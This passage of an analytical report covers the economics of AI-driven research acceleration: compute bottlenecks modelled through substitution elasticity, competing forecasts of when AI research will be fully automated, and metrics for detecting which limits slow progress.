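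*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a version by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt with σ = 1 and a = 0.55. The table uses the same value of a, varies σ, and holds compute for experiments fixed.

| Elasticity σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 6.6 | 24 |
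| 1 | 3.5 | 12.6 | None |
| 2 | 4.8 | 35 | None |

At σ = 0.5 the formula is the same as Amdahl's law with p = 0.55. From σ = 0.5 upwards, the results are fairly similar for ten times the labour but very different for a hundred times, so today's acceleration is a poor guide to what happens later. If labour at Anthropic has grown tenfold and the pace of software progress has doubled or tripled, σ could be between 0.5 and 0.8, which would put the ceiling anywhere from just above the present pace to 24 times the old one. If labour has grown only fourfold, σ = 1 also fits, and there may be no ceiling.

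In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) similarly thinks that a doubling from extra labour rules out the strong bottlenecks some economists have proposed, like the one in the table's first row. But compute could still become a constraint later, which Davidson always considered the most plausible version of the bottleneck argument. Chan and colleagues also expect some speed-up from AI, but they say a shortage of compute could dampen it, citing work by Erdil and Barnett, Whitfill and Wu, and Ho.

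Davidson's argument against strong bottlenecks assumes that only labour grew faster than before. Tadepalli questions this, because a company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. After accounting for this extra compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI caused less than half of the acceleration. METR's statement about training compute doesn't settle whether compute for experiments also grew faster, because a company can shift chips from other uses to experiments.

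If Tadepalli is right, even a strong bottleneck could be consistent with METR's figures. If σ = 0.2, doubling compute and adding a great deal of labour would make software progress about 2.4 times as fast. One could still call AI the underlying cause, because without it the company would not have needed the extra compute. But further acceleration would depend on getting more chips, which developers have to order long in advance. Tadepalli also concludes that governments wanting to slow AI research should restrict the compute available for it.

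Some experiments are also hard to shrink. A thousand AI researchers with a few chips each could have missed both the late instability in Intel's 8-bit run and the slow data loading on the Korean cluster. Davidson also suggests that the benefits of many new algorithms may only appear at larger scale. If so, software progress would slow whenever training runs stopped growing. But Beam's final loss matched the prediction from much smaller models, so developers can learn a great deal without full-size runs. How much compute research needs depends on how often small tests give misleading results, and agents could make that less common by designing better tests.

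### A feedback loop or a faster pace

Davidson treats when AI will automate all AI research and what happens afterwards as separate questions. Better models do more research, which produces better models, but this loop can still slow down as good ideas become harder to find. It speeds up only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner despite that difficulty. Davidson treats METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation will come earlier and as moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating after that. Even if the loop doesn't speed itself up, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

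The limits on training would act at different points in this loop. Human approval adds a fixed delay to every new model. A two-week approval hardly matters when a model takes a year to develop, but it takes up half the time between models if development shrinks to two weeks. A step that has little effect on progress today could therefore become the main constraint later, unless people shorten or drop it.

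### Forecasts for 2027 and 2040

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its forecasts sharply within days of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. Before this update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

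They calculate that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Raising METR's factor of 2 to the power of 0.8, for AI's estimated share, gives the same number. Starting from 1.4, the figure for all developers, would give only 1.3. In their most aggressive forecast before METR's assessment, the chance of reaching 1.7 by November was less than 4%.

Lifland and colleagues tried several methods. Extrapolating how good AI is at choosing research ideas gives July or September 2027. Anthropic's record of how much of its research AI does gives late 2027, and employees' reports of their own speed-up give mid-2028. A fuller model that includes the effects of automation gives a median of February 2027 if AI's contribution reached 1.7 in November, and a later date if that contribution was 1.2 in May. The closeness of these dates is less reassuring because several of the methods rely on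 METR's assessment or on Anthropic's own data. If Anthropic's progress is unusual or its figures are too high, many of the dates would be wrong in the same direction.

The definition allows most of the human work that remains in a training run to continue. A company could dismiss every human researcher and still employ technicians to replace failed GPUs, buyers to negotiate for memory, lawyers to license data and executives to approve a release. Lifland and colleagues could therefore be right about 2027 even if end-to-end automation were still years away.

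In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and human research staff to slow, which would by itself slow AI progress. Their forecast relies on automation to more than make up for this.

The forecast depends more on judgment. In the fuller model's median case, AI in September 2026 was already as good as a median researcher at picking ideas worth testing. That seems generous, given that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Newsroom America notes that RL is hard to apply when success takes a long time to confirm, as it does in choosing a research direction. In August the group had preferred to base its forecasts on coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated how much AI speeds up software engineers and how quickly the amount above 1x doubles, so that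 a 3x speed-up becomes 5x after one doubling and 9x after two. But coding is easy to check, so it may be a poor guide to how fast judgment improves.

The group also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. This assumption leaves out the authority to stop a run, which OpenAI used during the summer. Lifland and colleagues want companies to use that authority to pause, so they are not predicting that companies won't pause.

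Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects much slower change. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a recorded discussion with Kokotajlo, Erdil put the chance of a self-accelerating loop in the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but this can't be compared directly with 2027 because an AI company could replace its researchers long before AI could do every other kind of work.

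Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about what better AI could achieve with fixed resources. The loop requires AI to keep finding much better uses for the same chips and roughly the same amount of outside data, over many orders of magnitude, before the gains run out. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence to expect this. This doubt concerns compute and data, so it would apply even if models had excellent judgment and companies gave them full authority. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as the need for so much data to disappear fairly quickly once AI research accelerates.

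The disagreement about data depends on whose expertise improves the data. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) argues that it is mostly the expertise of machine-learning researchers, which AI could replace along with the rest of their work. A study that Patel funded compared public training corpora and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filters and synthetic text, and agents can already write working filters.

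However, that study covers only pretraining, and developers still pay lawyers and other experts to write tasks for the later stages. Cindy Wu had objected that the hard part is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat. Patel answered that good general measures of progress exist, such as the loss on unseen text or how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. These would let an automated researcher test a new learning method without a lawyer's help, but they would not measure whether a contract was well written. A company could therefore automate much of its AI research and still need outside experts to make the resulting model useful in their fields.

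### Signs that a limit is holding research back

Data that companies already have could settle some of these disputes. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. The table pairs some of these metrics with the pattern we would expect if a particular limit were slowing progress.

| Limit | Metrics | Expected pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for experiments | Distribution of compute; capital share of research spending | Experiments take up more chips and money, while progress stops accelerating |
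| Human review | Researchers' use of time; past failures of oversight | Researchers spend more of the day checking AI's work, or more mistakes get past them |
| Human authority | AI use in high-stakes decisions; lists of what AI may do | Agents get better, but their permissions stay the same and finished work waits for approval |
| AI's ability in real research | Tests of research skills; controlled comparisons of people with and without AI | Test scores rise much faster than the amount of research people complete |
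| Shortage of researchers | Headcount; staff surveys | The company keeps hiring researchers although staff report large gains from AI |

The share of research budgets spent on compute could help estimate σ. If labour and compute are complements and AI makes labour plentiful, companies should spend a growing share on compute for experiments. If σ is 1, the share should stay about the same. But AI agents doing research run on the same chips as the experiments, so a company would have to record the two uses separately. Otherwise, replacing a salaried researcher with an agent would raise measured compute spending, which could be mistaken for a sign that compute for experiments is scarce.

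Chan and colleagues recommend using these metrics together because each is imperfect. Falling headcount, for example, could mean that AI has replaced researchers or that the company is short of money. Automation is the more likely explanation if progress also speeds up and the remaining staff spend less time on review.

Anthropic's redactions show why companies may not want to publish such figures. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of them confidentially, including the distribution of compute and the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Outside researchers can already start to estimate headcount and the distribution of compute from public sources.
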